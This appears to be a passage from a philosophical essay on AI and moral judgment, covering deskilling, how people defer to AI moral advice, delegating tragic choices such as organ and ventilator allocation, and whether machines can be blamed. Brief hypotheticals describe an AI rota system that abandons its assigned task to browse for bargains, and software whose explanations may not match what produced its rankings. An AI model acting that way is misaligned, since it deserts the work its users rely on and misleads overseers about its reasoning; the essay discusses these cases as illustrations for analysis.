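| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of its original level. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. All 19 doctors were experienced, so they were the kind of adults Yang trusts to stay in practice.

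Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, however, and there was no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be a problem for patients but might be easier to reverse.

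The doctors were presumably as answerable for a missed growth after the AI arrived as before, including in the examinations they did alone. If the decline was real, accountability did not prevent it, possibly because a missed adenoma gives no immediate sign, so the doctors had little chance to notice that they were finding fewer. Mistakes in moral judgment are often at least as hard to notice, although spotting a growth on a screen is a very different skill from weighing one patient's claim against another's.

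### Explanations and the pull of advice

The remaining objection is that people cannot engage properly with a machine whose reasoning they cannot see. Yang replies that they don't need to understand all the computation. Language models can already explain their reasoning when asked, and future moral machines could have similar abilities, so people should be able to examine the parts that matter for their decision.

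How good this reply is depends on what the explanation is for. If the committee wants reasons to consider, it matters little whether those reasons produced the recommendation, because a good reason for choosing Ruth is good wherever it came from. But if the committee wants to check the software, an explanation that doesn't match the process is worse than none. For example, the software might correctly report that Ruth has the better predicted survival but omit that distance lowered Daniel's figure. The members may then spend the meeting discussing survival without ever learning that they had a question of fairness to discuss. The risk is greater if one system produces the ranking and a language model attached to it writes the explanation.

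A set of experiments shows how easily a recommendation can come with plausible reasons that don't explain what produced it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer offering $300. The model wrote four fluent sentences for keeping the promise, about trust and integrity, and four for breaking it, about the uses of an extra $100 and how the uncle would probably understand. A reader could study either passage closely without discovering that the researchers had decided which side the model would take.

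In a first study with 189 participants, those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the generous advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no significant difference, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

In a second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot, and then answered again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had designed the chatbot to give absurd answers. Asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated it as a poor adviser. Yet when it gave the prepared selfish advice, they moved about 18 points towards the selfish option, as far as people who had used the sensible version. These figures may be somewhat high, because Landes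 and colleagues chose the two dilemmas on which advice had the most effect in the first study.

Their third study is the most relevant to Yang's reply. It gave 663 people a recommendation to take the selfish option, along with good reasons, ridiculous reasons or only a restatement of the dilemma. With only the restatement, answers moved about 7 points towards the recommendation. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. With the ridiculous reasons, which included the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels, answers moved about 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong.

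The study could have missed a modest benefit from good reasons, because it had only enough participants to be fairly sure of detecting a difference of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the team also report that Krügel and colleagues independently found, using a life-and-death dilemma, that adding a justification did not make advice more persuasive.

People may have explanations available and still not use them as Yang hopes. They seem to notice nonsense, but a hospital ranking system's errors will probably come with plausible explanations. Yang could fairly point out that nobody was going to ask these participants to defend their answers, and that a committee facing Daniel's family might read more carefully. The experiments show how people treat moral advice when little depends on it, as is the case for most of their small moral decisions.

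### Reliance in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers, examines what happens when people seek out AI advice, rather than receiving it unasked as they do in experiments. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", which includes conversations that could leave users with a distorted picture of reality. Severe cases of that kind were rare, at roughly one conversation in 1,300, which the researchers estimate would amount to about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user were more common, at about one conversation in 300, and were associated with a higher risk of disempowerment. Software development made up around 40% of use and carried minimal risk.

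These figures suggest that most people who talk to a chatbot are not handing over their judgment to it, but they are less reassuring about gradual erosion. A person who asks every day how to answer a difficult email, or whether she owes her sister an apology, may never have a conversation that anyone would classify as severe. Each request is sensible, but Eisikovits and Feldman fear the cumulative effect. A sample of conversations from a single week cannot show whether a person is becoming less able to decide such things alone.

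Almost no research has measured moral skill over time. The Polish study compared periods some months apart, but it measured a visual skill. The experiments on moral advice measured changes of opinion within a session. The chatbot study described earlier also measured opinions, though it followed people for two weeks. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, says the technology is too new and too powerful for anyone to wait for a longitudinal study. It proposes philosophical analysis and social psychology experiments instead.

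Part of the difficulty is that moral skill has no obvious equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. But researchers could test whether people still notice the moral issues in a case without knowing who ought to get the liver. They could have ethics committees review case files without AI software, before and after a year of using it, and record how often someone asks unprompted whether it is fair to count a patient's distance from the clinic. Comparing these committees with others that went without the software all year would show how much of any change was due to the AI.

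## The case for handing some moral decisions to machines

Yang and the critics disagree about whether people will keep their moral judgment, but both sides want them to. The people affected by these decisions may have other priorities. When an ethics committee judges badly, a patient suffers, and he may care more about getting a good decision than about who made it. Some philosophers argue for reasons like this that people should hand certain moral decisions over to machines. If they are right, a safeguard that kept people judging everything for themselves would sometimes do harm.

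### The argument from better outcomes

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the boldest version of this case, a principle of deference that makes no exception for moral beliefs. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs.

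A more modest version of the argument needs only a machine that does better than people at a particular task. Lange, who ends up rejecting full deference, calls this the track-record argument and traces it to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority reliably outperforms a person, that person will be right most often by adopting its verdicts outright, and mixing in her own opinion risks making her less accurate. Suppose software correctly predicts whether a patient will survive the first year after a transplant 90% of the time, a surgeon manages 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 26, and the software will be right in 18 of those. If the surgeon sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen without any insight into who is right, she will be right in about 85 cases, compared with 90 if she always followed the software.

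She can do better than the software only if she has some idea which eight disagreements she is right about. Lange thinks that people sometimes have reasons an AI system has missed, but that they may assume a system with such a good record has already accounted for them.

Doctors can eventually compare survival predictions with what happened, but it is much less clear what a track record in ethics would consist of. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has a history of, for example, heavy drinking. On average, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the drinking almost exactly as people did (4.43 on a five-point scale, against 4.42). But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models mostly chose at random and rated it unfair to count the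 patient's behaviour against him. Letting the models reason for longer did not close this gap, and may have widened it.

Someone who favours deferring to the models could conclude that they reason better and so avoid a common prejudice, while a sceptic could conclude that they learned an odd principle in training and apply it consistently. More accuracy tests wouldn't settle which view is right. A hospital that handed these decisions to the models would be adopting something close to a lottery, whether or not anyone there intended it.

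Eisikovits and Feldman raise a moral objection to their own position. If algorithms come to treat people more fairly than officials have, the people whom officials have mistreated seem to deserve the better decisions, and perhaps a virtuous judge would give up her work to a machine that did it better. They answer that people value both good outcomes and the ability to judge, so society should at least discuss whether fairer decisions are worth losing that ability.

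This leaves the objection mostly unanswered, because the defendant bears the harm if the judge makes a mistake while practicing moral judgment. It is hard to imagine justifying two extra years in prison to a man by telling him that his case helped maintain the judge's practical wisdom.

Eisikovits and Feldman could make a stronger argument by appealing to the interests of future defendants. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate, although a more experienced surgeon would often do better, because future patients will need surgeons too. Courts and committees might likewise keep making some decisions themselves, so that somebody can still tell when the software goes wrong. But this argument justifies only as much practice as future patients or defendants need, and trainees operate under supervision.

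*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes a change in how Britain allocates livers. Livers used to go to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre then offered them to patients according to estimated need. Since 2018, a national scheme has offered most of them using a statistical score that combines a patient's predicted survival on the waiting list with predicted survival after a transplant. After the change, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and livers shifted from younger patients to older ones.

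So the formula did save people, which is a strong reason to use it. Whether the new distribution is fairer is a moral question, and we can't settle it by showing that the formula is accurate. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, complained that each variable's weight was unclear and asked for peer review and a transparent presentation of the score.

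### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes a different case for delegation, one that doesn't require the machine to be more accurate than a person. It concerns choices in which moral obligations conflict, none clearly outweighs the others, and a person will fail to meet at least one of them whatever she decides.

Danaher takes from Bernard Williams the idea that such choices leave a "moral remainder". Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. If a man believes he married on a Friday and then finds a Saturday date on the certificate, he gives up the old belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, he still wants the fellowship after choosing Aruba. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients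 still feels an obligation to the one she let die.

Someone could deny this by arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Or they could argue that one patient's claim outweighs the other's, perhaps because more years of healthy life are at stake. Danaher replies, following Lisa Tessman, that values such as freedom and equality can't be measured on a single scale, and that each person is irreplaceable, so saving one patient doesn't discharge the duty to the other. He adds that his argument may hold even if choices only *seem* tragic, or if people are unsure whether they are, because the distress is real anyway. He is right about the distress, but if one patient did have the stronger claim, whoever passed that patient over made a mistake, and it is less obvious that nobody should answer for it.

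Danaher describes three ways of coping:

- "Illusionism" means persuading oneself that the choice wasn't tragic. It protects people from guilt and paralysis, but it depends on ignoring the truth and can collapse.
- "Delegation" means getting someone or something else to choose. Two farmers who can't agree on a fair division of a field may go to an arbitrator, who does the moral reasoning for them. The person who delegates gets less practice at judging, however, and the burden may simply land on somebody else.
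- "Responsibilisation" means making the choice and living with it. This develops moral agency, but it exposes people to guilt and to blame for a result that they could not have made right.

Machines change the second option because, as far as anyone can tell, present ones don't suffer. Software won't lie awake over the farmers, as a human arbitrator might. But this benefit disappears if everyone then traces the machine's decision back to the person who used it, since she will feel the guilt and take the blame after all. Danaher therefore thinks that people must accept some responsibility gaps to get the benefit, by which he mainly means that nobody should expect her to take responsibility for the choice in the first place. Whether such gaps exist is disputed, and his argument assumes that they can.

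His example of a burden that falls on others is the work of reviewing disturbing posts for social media companies. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper for Jotwell in 2022, suggests that a gap in accountability might be worth accepting if an algorithm did this work equally well. But much of the harm to moderators comes from having to look at the material. A company could spare them that by using software and still answer for every post the software removed.

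### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A man of 50 has a 40% chance of surviving if he gets it, and would then expect to live another 30 years. A woman of 80 has a 50% chance and would expect another 8 years. The hospital's software assigns the ventilator to the man.

The clinician doesn't have to weigh one of her patients against the other. She won't spend the next year wondering whether she preferred the man because he reminded her of her brother, and on Danaher's view nobody should blame her for the outcome. She still has to carry out the decision, and probably tell the woman's son.

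The son loses the chance to face a person who made the decision. After a moral incident, people want to ask questions, hear an explanation and hold someone responsible, according to research cited in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026). In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people facing a life-changing decision deserve "recognition respect", the respect due to any human being as a moral equal. She thinks this requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of deciding about that particular person, and that passing on a machine's output doesn't do this, even if the output is right. Susienka mainly has less hurried decisions in mind, such as those of judges, so her argument applies better to the ethics committee than to a crowded emergency ward. Even in the ward, the son might reasonably want to know that somebody had thought about his mother.

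The clinician's relief and the son's loss are largely the same thing. She could give him what Susienka says he deserves by examining the recommendation, deciding that she agreed with it and telling him that the decision was hers. But she would then bear the burden that the software was supposed to spare her.

The people who set up the software also chose its rule, which was to save as many years of life as possible. It picked the man because giving him the ventilator would save 12 expected years, against 4 for the woman. If the rule had been to save as many lives as possible, it would have picked the woman, since that would save 0.5 expected lives, against 0.4 for the man. A lottery would have given them equal chances.

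*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) used data to develop triage guidelines, but people chose the aim of maximising lives saved. The paper notes that 26 US states have guidelines for allocating scarce medical resources, and argues that triage rules must be open to public debate, so they must be simple enough to interpret. Similarly, the Liver Advisory Group at NHSBT, the body responsible for Britain's liver policy, wrote that policy, and another NHSBT group reviews it every year. These people make the tragic choice in advance, with more time than the clinician has and for patients they will probably never meet. That seems a better way to make the choice, and it gives the son somebody to question.

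Danaher acknowledges that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers may have to spell out a compromise that a human decision-maker could leave vague. Research on software that predicts reoffending, for example, showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met at once. He answers that designers can sometimes hide how a system weighs the considerations, so that nobody has to confront the trade-off. This may comfort the clinician, but it has the serious drawback of stopping the son and the public from finding out that age had decided the matter.

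### The decision to delegate

The hospital's managers chose to use the software, and they can be asked why. Ezio Di Nucci goes further and argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine remain fully responsible for the result. If managers would be responsible for an allocation they made themselves, he asks, why would they be less responsible for one they had a machine make?

Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the decision that follows is not, just as the farmers may be right to go to an arbitrator who then divides the field badly. He adds that people who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slower to blame those who delegate them. His most important reply is that perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the tragic choice in the first place, in which case delegating it doesn't remove any responsibility that ought to exist.

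This last reply also applies to choices made by people. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then a clinician who makes one carefully and in good faith doesn't deserve blame either, and the hospital could tell her and the family so without buying any software. Danaher's case for machines then rests on a psychological claim, that people blame themselves and others too readily, and on his hope that machines will break the habit. They might, but a hospital could also try protecting its staff from unfair blame.

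It could do this while keeping the decision open to questions. Under Bovens's sense of accountability, the managers may have to explain why they delegated and why they chose that rule, even if everyone agrees that they did nothing wrong. Danaher's argument about the harm of blame gives no reason to excuse them from explaining.

Delegating without such questions also invites what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility and keep others from demanding an account. A hospital that had bought too few ventilators might find it convenient to describe every death as a tragic choice made by the software. Danaher responds that before people delegate, they should openly discuss whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits are worth the loss of agency. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate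 those harmed without making any individual liable.

So somebody has to decide which choices are tragic, and this takes much the same judgment as making them. Software may be little help. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify when options are incommensurable, meaning impossible to rank on a common scale. Such an agent would treat a tragic choice like any other calculation.

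The philosopher Ruth Chang would also draw the line in almost the opposite place. In *Human in the Loop!*, she welcomes machines that make many decisions for people, but wants them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human. In a hard choice, as she defines it, the options are "on a par": they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She argues that being on a par never makes it permissible to choose between options by flipping a coin. Her hard choices need not be tragic, since they include whether to live in the city or the country, but the ventilator case could plausibly be both hard in her sense and tragic. Chang would want a person to decide it, whereas Danaher would leave it to the machine for the clinician's sake.

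Lotteries also pose a problem for Danaher's argument, because they too spare the clinician from choosing and are much easier to understand than a machine. He accepts that lotteries are sometimes best, but prefers a machine that weighs reasons when the considerations are less evenly balanced or too numerous for people to handle. But when the considerations are less evenly balanced, one option is more likely to be better, which weakens the case for holding nobody accountable for choosing the worse one.

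### How far the argument reaches

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) try to extend the case for responsibility gaps beyond tragic choices. They imagine a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should process applications for financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If 50 people in 1,000 wrongly lose their money either way, using officials also makes some of those officials responsible for wronging someone. Munch and colleagues think this is bad for the officials even if nobody ever finds out. They compare it with the case of a parent who hopes their daughter didn't start a fight she was in, even though the security footage is lost and no one will ever know.

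The intuition about the daughter is persuasive, but it matters little in the benefits office. Munch and colleagues claim only that we have some reason to welcome a gap and that other reasons may outweigh it. They also grant that the government would plausibly remain at least partly responsible. An applicant who can't pay her rent has a stronger claim to someone who can explain and correct the mistake than an official has to a clear record.

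The argument from accuracy applies when people have already decided on a goal and can check which method achieves it more often. Predicting survival meets both conditions, and much of organ allocation may too, once the public has had a say in the rule. The argument doesn't apply to choosing the rule, or to a quarrel between sisters in which nobody can say what the correct answer would be.

How widely Danaher's argument applies depends on how common tragic choices are. He thinks they are everywhere, and includes giving to one good charity when another also needs the money. By that standard, the phone call about police officers' orphans also presents a tragic choice, and handing all such choices to machines would cause the erosion that Eisikovits and Feldman fear. Danaher sees this danger and says that people must not delegate too much. His case is strongest for grave choices between people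 with comparable claims, where a reliable system applies a rule that someone else has publicly defended.

The choice between Ruth and Daniel might be one of these, if their claims to the liver were comparable. But that wouldn't excuse everything about how the committee's software ranked them. Its designers could have left out Daniel's distance from the clinic, or the hospital could have arranged follow-up care nearer his home.

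## Whether holding a machine responsible means anything

If the software's ranking was unfair to Daniel, his family might ask why they shouldn't blame the software. Yang calls that kind of blame "normatively thin". People can say a machine is responsible, but nothing they do to it will serve the moral purposes of blame, punishment or redress. On Yang's view, even if the family condemned the software and the hospital deleted it, they would not have held anyone responsible.

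Yang argues that a machine doesn't meet the conditions for moral responsibility, and that blaming it anyway achieves none of the things that blame is for. Critics have disputed both claims. Even if Yang is right about machines, that doesn't settle whether the committee is responsible.

### Control without feeling

Yang concedes more to machines than many sceptics do. In one example, an artificial moral agent coordinates the response to an environmental crisis, weighing fairness between generations against people's present welfare and revising its priorities as news comes in. If told to cut current emissions, it might propose investing in clean-energy research instead. Yang thinks such a machine would be deliberating about means to an end, which Aristotle required for choice, and so could meet the control condition.

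One objection to holding a machine responsible is that its designers gave it its purpose. Yang replies that people don't choose their ultimate purpose either. For Aristotle, everyone wants to flourish and deliberates only about how to do it, so if responsibility required choosing one's final end, nobody would be responsible for anything. It also doesn't matter much that the machine might have to obey orders, since people are still agents even though others can coerce them. If the machine warned its operators, suggested alternatives and was still overruled, it would have an excuse for that one act, as a person acting under coercion would.

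Yang argues that the machine fails the epistemic condition. It could have all the facts and still not perceive what matters morally, because feelings are part of that perception. We grasp that another person's suffering matters partly because it can pain us, and we notice our own moral failures partly because we can feel ashamed. People develop these responses through an upbringing that teaches them to enjoy acting well and feel bad about acting badly. Training a machine with rewards resembles this upbringing, but the machine feels nothing. Yang imagines a robot firefighter that assigns a high value to saving lives but doesn't know what it is like to have a family waiting at home.

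The robot plainly lacks something, but it is less obvious that it lacks knowledge. Suppose the committee's software attached a note that distance had lowered Daniel's score, that distance often goes with low income, and that many people would consider this unfair. The software would have identified the feature that the members overlooked. Yang would answer that the software had registered the feature without grasping why it matters. But some philosophers think that awareness of the feature that makes an act wrong is enough for blame, so Yang needs the more demanding Aristotelian view.

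Yang's view would also seem to excuse a man who has never felt pity or shame, since he would lack moral perception too. Many people would blame him all the more for his coldness. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) leaves open whether psychopaths are blameworthy.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List proposes that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. He says explicitly that consciousness isn't required, so he and Yang could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is responsible. List didn't think existing AI systems met his conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why a future one couldn't.

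### A test for artificial moral advisers

Constantinescu and colleagues are stricter than Yang about control. In *Blame It on the AI?* (2022), they draw four conditions from Aristotle and arrange them in a flowchart. A responsible agent has to:

- cause the outcome on its own initiative;
- act without coercion;
- know the relevant details of the situation;
- be able to weigh the moral significance of what it does.

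They apply this test to an app that gives personalised moral advice, using a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, his father will die and his organs will save three people, but if they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam asks the app what to do and follows its advice.

The app meets none of the criteria. Adam set the goal and started the process. The app's training and the preferences he entered limit what it can recommend. It depends on him for the details of his father's life and has no moral experience to draw on when weighing them.

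Some of these failures are more convincing than others. To show that the app isn't free, Constantinescu and colleagues compare it to a threatened voter rather than one who has read a newspaper endorsement. But a threatened voter would rather vote differently, whereas the app's training doesn't override any preference, because whatever preferences the app has came from that training. Training seems more like an upbringing than a threat, and Yang's point about ultimate purposes applies here too. The app's lack of knowledge also depends on its design, since an app with access to the father's letters and medical records might have more information than Adam.

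The fourth failure is harder to fix through better design. Constantinescu and colleagues think weighing a moral choice well takes practice and a personal history, and that an app has neither. This is close to Yang's worry about the firefighter, because in both cases the machine has not lived a life from which it could learn what matters.

### What people can do to a machine

Yang also argues that holding someone responsible usually has two aims, to punish the wrongdoer and to provide redress for the victim. Fines, imprisonment and public criticism punish people because people find them burdensome. Redress involves more than money, since victims also want others to recognise that someone wronged them and has to answer for it. Holding a machine responsible achieves neither aim if it can't suffer or feel guilt. Yang compares punishing such a machine to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill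 and injured someone.

If the hospital concludes that the software treated Daniel unfairly, it could shut the software down, retrain it without distance as a factor, or restrict it to estimating survival instead of ranking patients.

| Purpose | What these measures do to the software | What else could serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing a cost on the wrongdoer | Nothing it can feel | A sanction on a person or organisation at fault |
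| Recognising the victim | Nothing by themselves | An explanation and apology from people |
| Preventing a repeat | Often a great deal | Better testing and closer human review |
| Deterring others | Nothing that frightens other software | Fines or lost sales for hospitals and suppliers |
| Compensating the victim | Nothing, since it owns nothing | Payment by the hospital, the supplier or an insurer |

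It is clearly still possible to prevent further harm when a machine caused it, and in some ways this is easier than with people. Disciplining one careless surgeon does little to improve other surgeons' skills, whereas a supplier can correct every copy of a program at once. But this doesn't require the idea of responsibility, just as a manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes without blaming the brakes. Yang accepts that such measures can be useful, and denies only that they amount to holding the machine responsible.

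Recognition is more complicated. Daniel's family receives none if a technician deletes the software without telling them. If the hospital's director tells them that the hospital has withdrawn the software because it counted Daniel's address against him, they may receive a great deal of recognition, but it comes from the director. The software could also generate an apology, but few families would find that an adequate substitute, and some would find it insulting.

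Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites a 1983 news report about a killing by a robot. A US jury awarded $10 million in compensation, which the robot itself did not pay.

### What blaming a machine can still achieve

Blame has purposes besides punishment and redress. Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether a machine is blameworthy from whether there is any point in blaming it. They agree with Yang that blame can't make a machine suffer as it may deserve, though they doubt that making wrongdoers suffer is valuable in any case. They argue that blaming a machine can still serve several other functions.

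One of these is changing behaviour. A system could pass complaints to a human supervisor who adjusts its priorities, or it could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges suggest that it might respond better than people do, because once corrected it wouldn't give in to temptation, and a well-designed system wouldn't retaliate by blaming its critics.

Other functions of blame don't depend on the machine responding. If a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety, someone who angrily condemns it protests against how it treats people, shows bystanders what she stands for, and may start a discussion about what cars should do. Altehenger and Menges point out that people condemn long-dead slaveholders for similar reasons, without expecting a reply.

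They also think that blame helps people manage their relationships. They imagine a household that uses an AI system to draw up the staff rota. After working well for years, the system starts neglecting the rota to search the internet for bargains, and the household stops relying on it. The philosopher Tim Scanlon holds that blaming someone is largely a matter of revising a relationship in this way.

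So if "normatively thin" means that blaming a machine is always pointless, Yang's claim is too strong. But some of these examples are weaker than they look. Someone who replaces an unreliable kettle has also stopped relying on it, and it would be odd to say that she blames it. Altehenger and Menges would reply that an AI system, unlike a kettle, has goals and can fail to live up to a standard. They may be right, but the household would respond in much the same way either way.

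The comparison with slaveholders is also imperfect, because dead slaveholders can't answer for what they did. The people who set the car's priorities usually can, so a pedestrian who wants the protest to have some effect should direct it at them. Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming a machine may let the real culprit off too easily. They claim only that people have some reason to blame machines, which other reasons can outweigh. They think that when the culprit is absent, it might still be worth condemning the machine on the spot to show solidarity with its victim.

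They also make a point that Yang doesn't consider. An important reason not to blame someone who isn't responsible is that it hurts an innocent person. This reason doesn't apply to a machine if blame can't hurt it. The same lack of feeling that makes blame useless as punishment therefore gives people less reason to hold back from blaming a machine in place of a person.

### Blame as a way of changing conduct

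Machines look like better candidates for blame on accounts such as Moritz Schlick's, which hold that blame is meant to improve future conduct. On this view, blaming the software would have worked if doctors' complaints led it to give less weight to distance. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin similarly sets aside the dispute over whether machines have what responsibility requires and asks what good blame and praise do. Gogoshin has argued elsewhere that machines could learn to adjust their behaviour in response to blame.

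Tigard wants a workable notion of artificial responsibility for much the same reason. He thinks that if people can't hold AI systems responsible by traditional standards and can't update their norms quickly, they may have to use fewer of these systems or keep humans overseeing them. He looks for ways of holding machines responsible that resemble how people already treat one another, including sanctions that a machine could learn from. He acknowledges that this falls short of the full responsibility people ascribe to human adults, and he expects sanctions to work less well on an AI system that surpasses humans in general intelligence.

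Accounts that treat blame only as a means of producing good effects have trouble explaining what is special about it. A spam filter improves when people complain about it, but hardly anyone would say it was to blame for a lost email. Tigard notes a related objection, that such accounts may not properly distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else.

They also give less support to blaming the software than they first seem to. If blame is meant to improve future conduct, people should direct it where it will improve conduct most. In Daniel's case this probably means the people who decided what the software should measure, and the committee members who could have asked. Tigard himself likens his view to that of Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed restoring accountability in computing through an explicit standard of care and strict liability for producers. Those measures apply to people and companies.

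Joanna Bryson drew a firmer practical conclusion in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. As Yang explains it, she means that people should treat robots as tools, because describing them as responsible agents shifts accountability from people to technology that can't bear it. She does not mean that robots deserve to be enslaved. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, likewise warns that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily the companies behind them can dodge responsibility.

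Bryson's argument is about which way of talking about and designing machines will keep people answerable, so it could be good advice even if List is right that machines might one day be responsible. But calling the ranking software a tool doesn't determine who was responsible for using it badly, because a tool may have a maker, an owner and several users.

### The comparison with companies

The most common argument for holding machines responsible is that people fine, sue and condemn companies, which can't feel shame either. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote several versions of it. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, for example, argues that since criminal law covers companies, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better.

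List makes the case more carefully. One of his examples, taken from Philip Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company that ran it was sloppy at every level and had terrible safety procedures. Even so, the law held nobody as responsible as such a disaster seemed to demand. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have made up the shortfall.

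List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the members of a company are responsible for what it does only if they played certain roles, such as carrying out the act, authorising it or designing the organisation. Even taken together, their responsibility may not add up to what a single person would have borne for doing the same thing. He holds that a group's responsibility is not reducible to that of its members. A company can also have procedures for judging its own conduct, such as an ethics committee, so other people can reason with it. List thinks an AI system could in principle have this ability too.

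Yang replies that corporate responsibility is "parasitic" on human responsibility. When a court fines a ferry company, people bear the loss. A company has conscious members who can feel the burden of blame on its behalf, but a machine does not.

Both may be right, because List is asking who did wrong and Yang is asking who feels the consequences. The ferry company could be responsible in a way that no employee was, even though people ultimately pay the whole fine. But Yang's reply has a weakness, because the people who feel the consequences may not be the ones at fault. A shareholder who bought shares in the week before the sinking also loses money.

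The comparison gives less support to holding machines responsible once List turns to practice. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, is fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance would cover fines and compensation. Where a system can't be made responsible, he suggests strict liability for its owners or operators. He wants to stop anyone from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by saying that "the algorithm did it". These rules would compensate victims' families and might well make the systems safer, but the money would come from people and companies, as Yang would expect.

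In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring something similar, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves. List replies that giving companies legal personhood doesn't excuse their directors, and that the same should hold for machines. That is true in principle, but courts and regulators would have to keep pursuing the people involved even when the machine was an easier target.

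### Conscious machines

Yang's argument would change if machines developed feelings. Yang cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's estimate of at least a 0.1% chance that some AI systems will have some degree of consciousness by 2030. Yang uses this low figure to show that the possibility deserves thought, not to predict that it will happen. In 2021, List thought that consciousness probably required a highly integrated kind of information processing that mammals' brains have and conventional computers lack, though he allowed that computers built more like brains might have it.

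On Yang's view, consciousness alone wouldn't make a machine responsible. A dog is conscious and can feel pain, but nobody thinks it understands what makes an allocation of livers unfair. The machine would also need something like pity and shame that responded to the right things. It would be hard to tell whether a machine had these feelings, since a language model can already describe shame fluently.

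If a machine could suffer from its punishment, holding it responsible would mean more, but people might also be able to wrong it. List regards consciousness as necessary for having moral rights that don't merely serve the interests of others, and a machine that could suffer would meet that condition. Before deleting its ranking software as a punishment, the hospital would have to ask whether the software deserved it, which it doesn't have to do now.

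The first premise of the accountability argument is that a machine can't bear responsibility, however capable it is. That premise therefore holds only for machines without the relevant feelings, and only if List is wrong to think that feelings don't matter. It seems safe to assume for the committee's present software.

### From the machine to a particular person

If the software isn't responsible for what happened to Daniel, it doesn't follow that the committee is, because some harms, such as those caused by a hurricane, are nobody's responsibility.

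Constantinescu and colleagues write that the app's failure to pass their test has the "direct implication" that humans always bear the responsibility when they rely on its advice. But a human also has to pass the test to be responsible. Adam probably does, because he knows his father, makes the decision himself and can take time to think. A user whose app gave her a false figure that she couldn't check might fail the third condition.

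A misreading of Matthias helps to hide a similar weakness in Yang's argument. Matthias traced responsibility gaps to the unpredictability of machines that learn, and concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap. Yang takes him to be warning that the gaps appear when people pretend that machines can be responsible. Giving up that pretence would not close the gaps Matthias described, because the machines would still be unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's point as a matter of degree, so that the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

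Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Nobody can punish the weapon. The officer who ordered its use could take the blame, but might have had no control over what it did, so insisting that a human must be responsible can produce a scapegoat.

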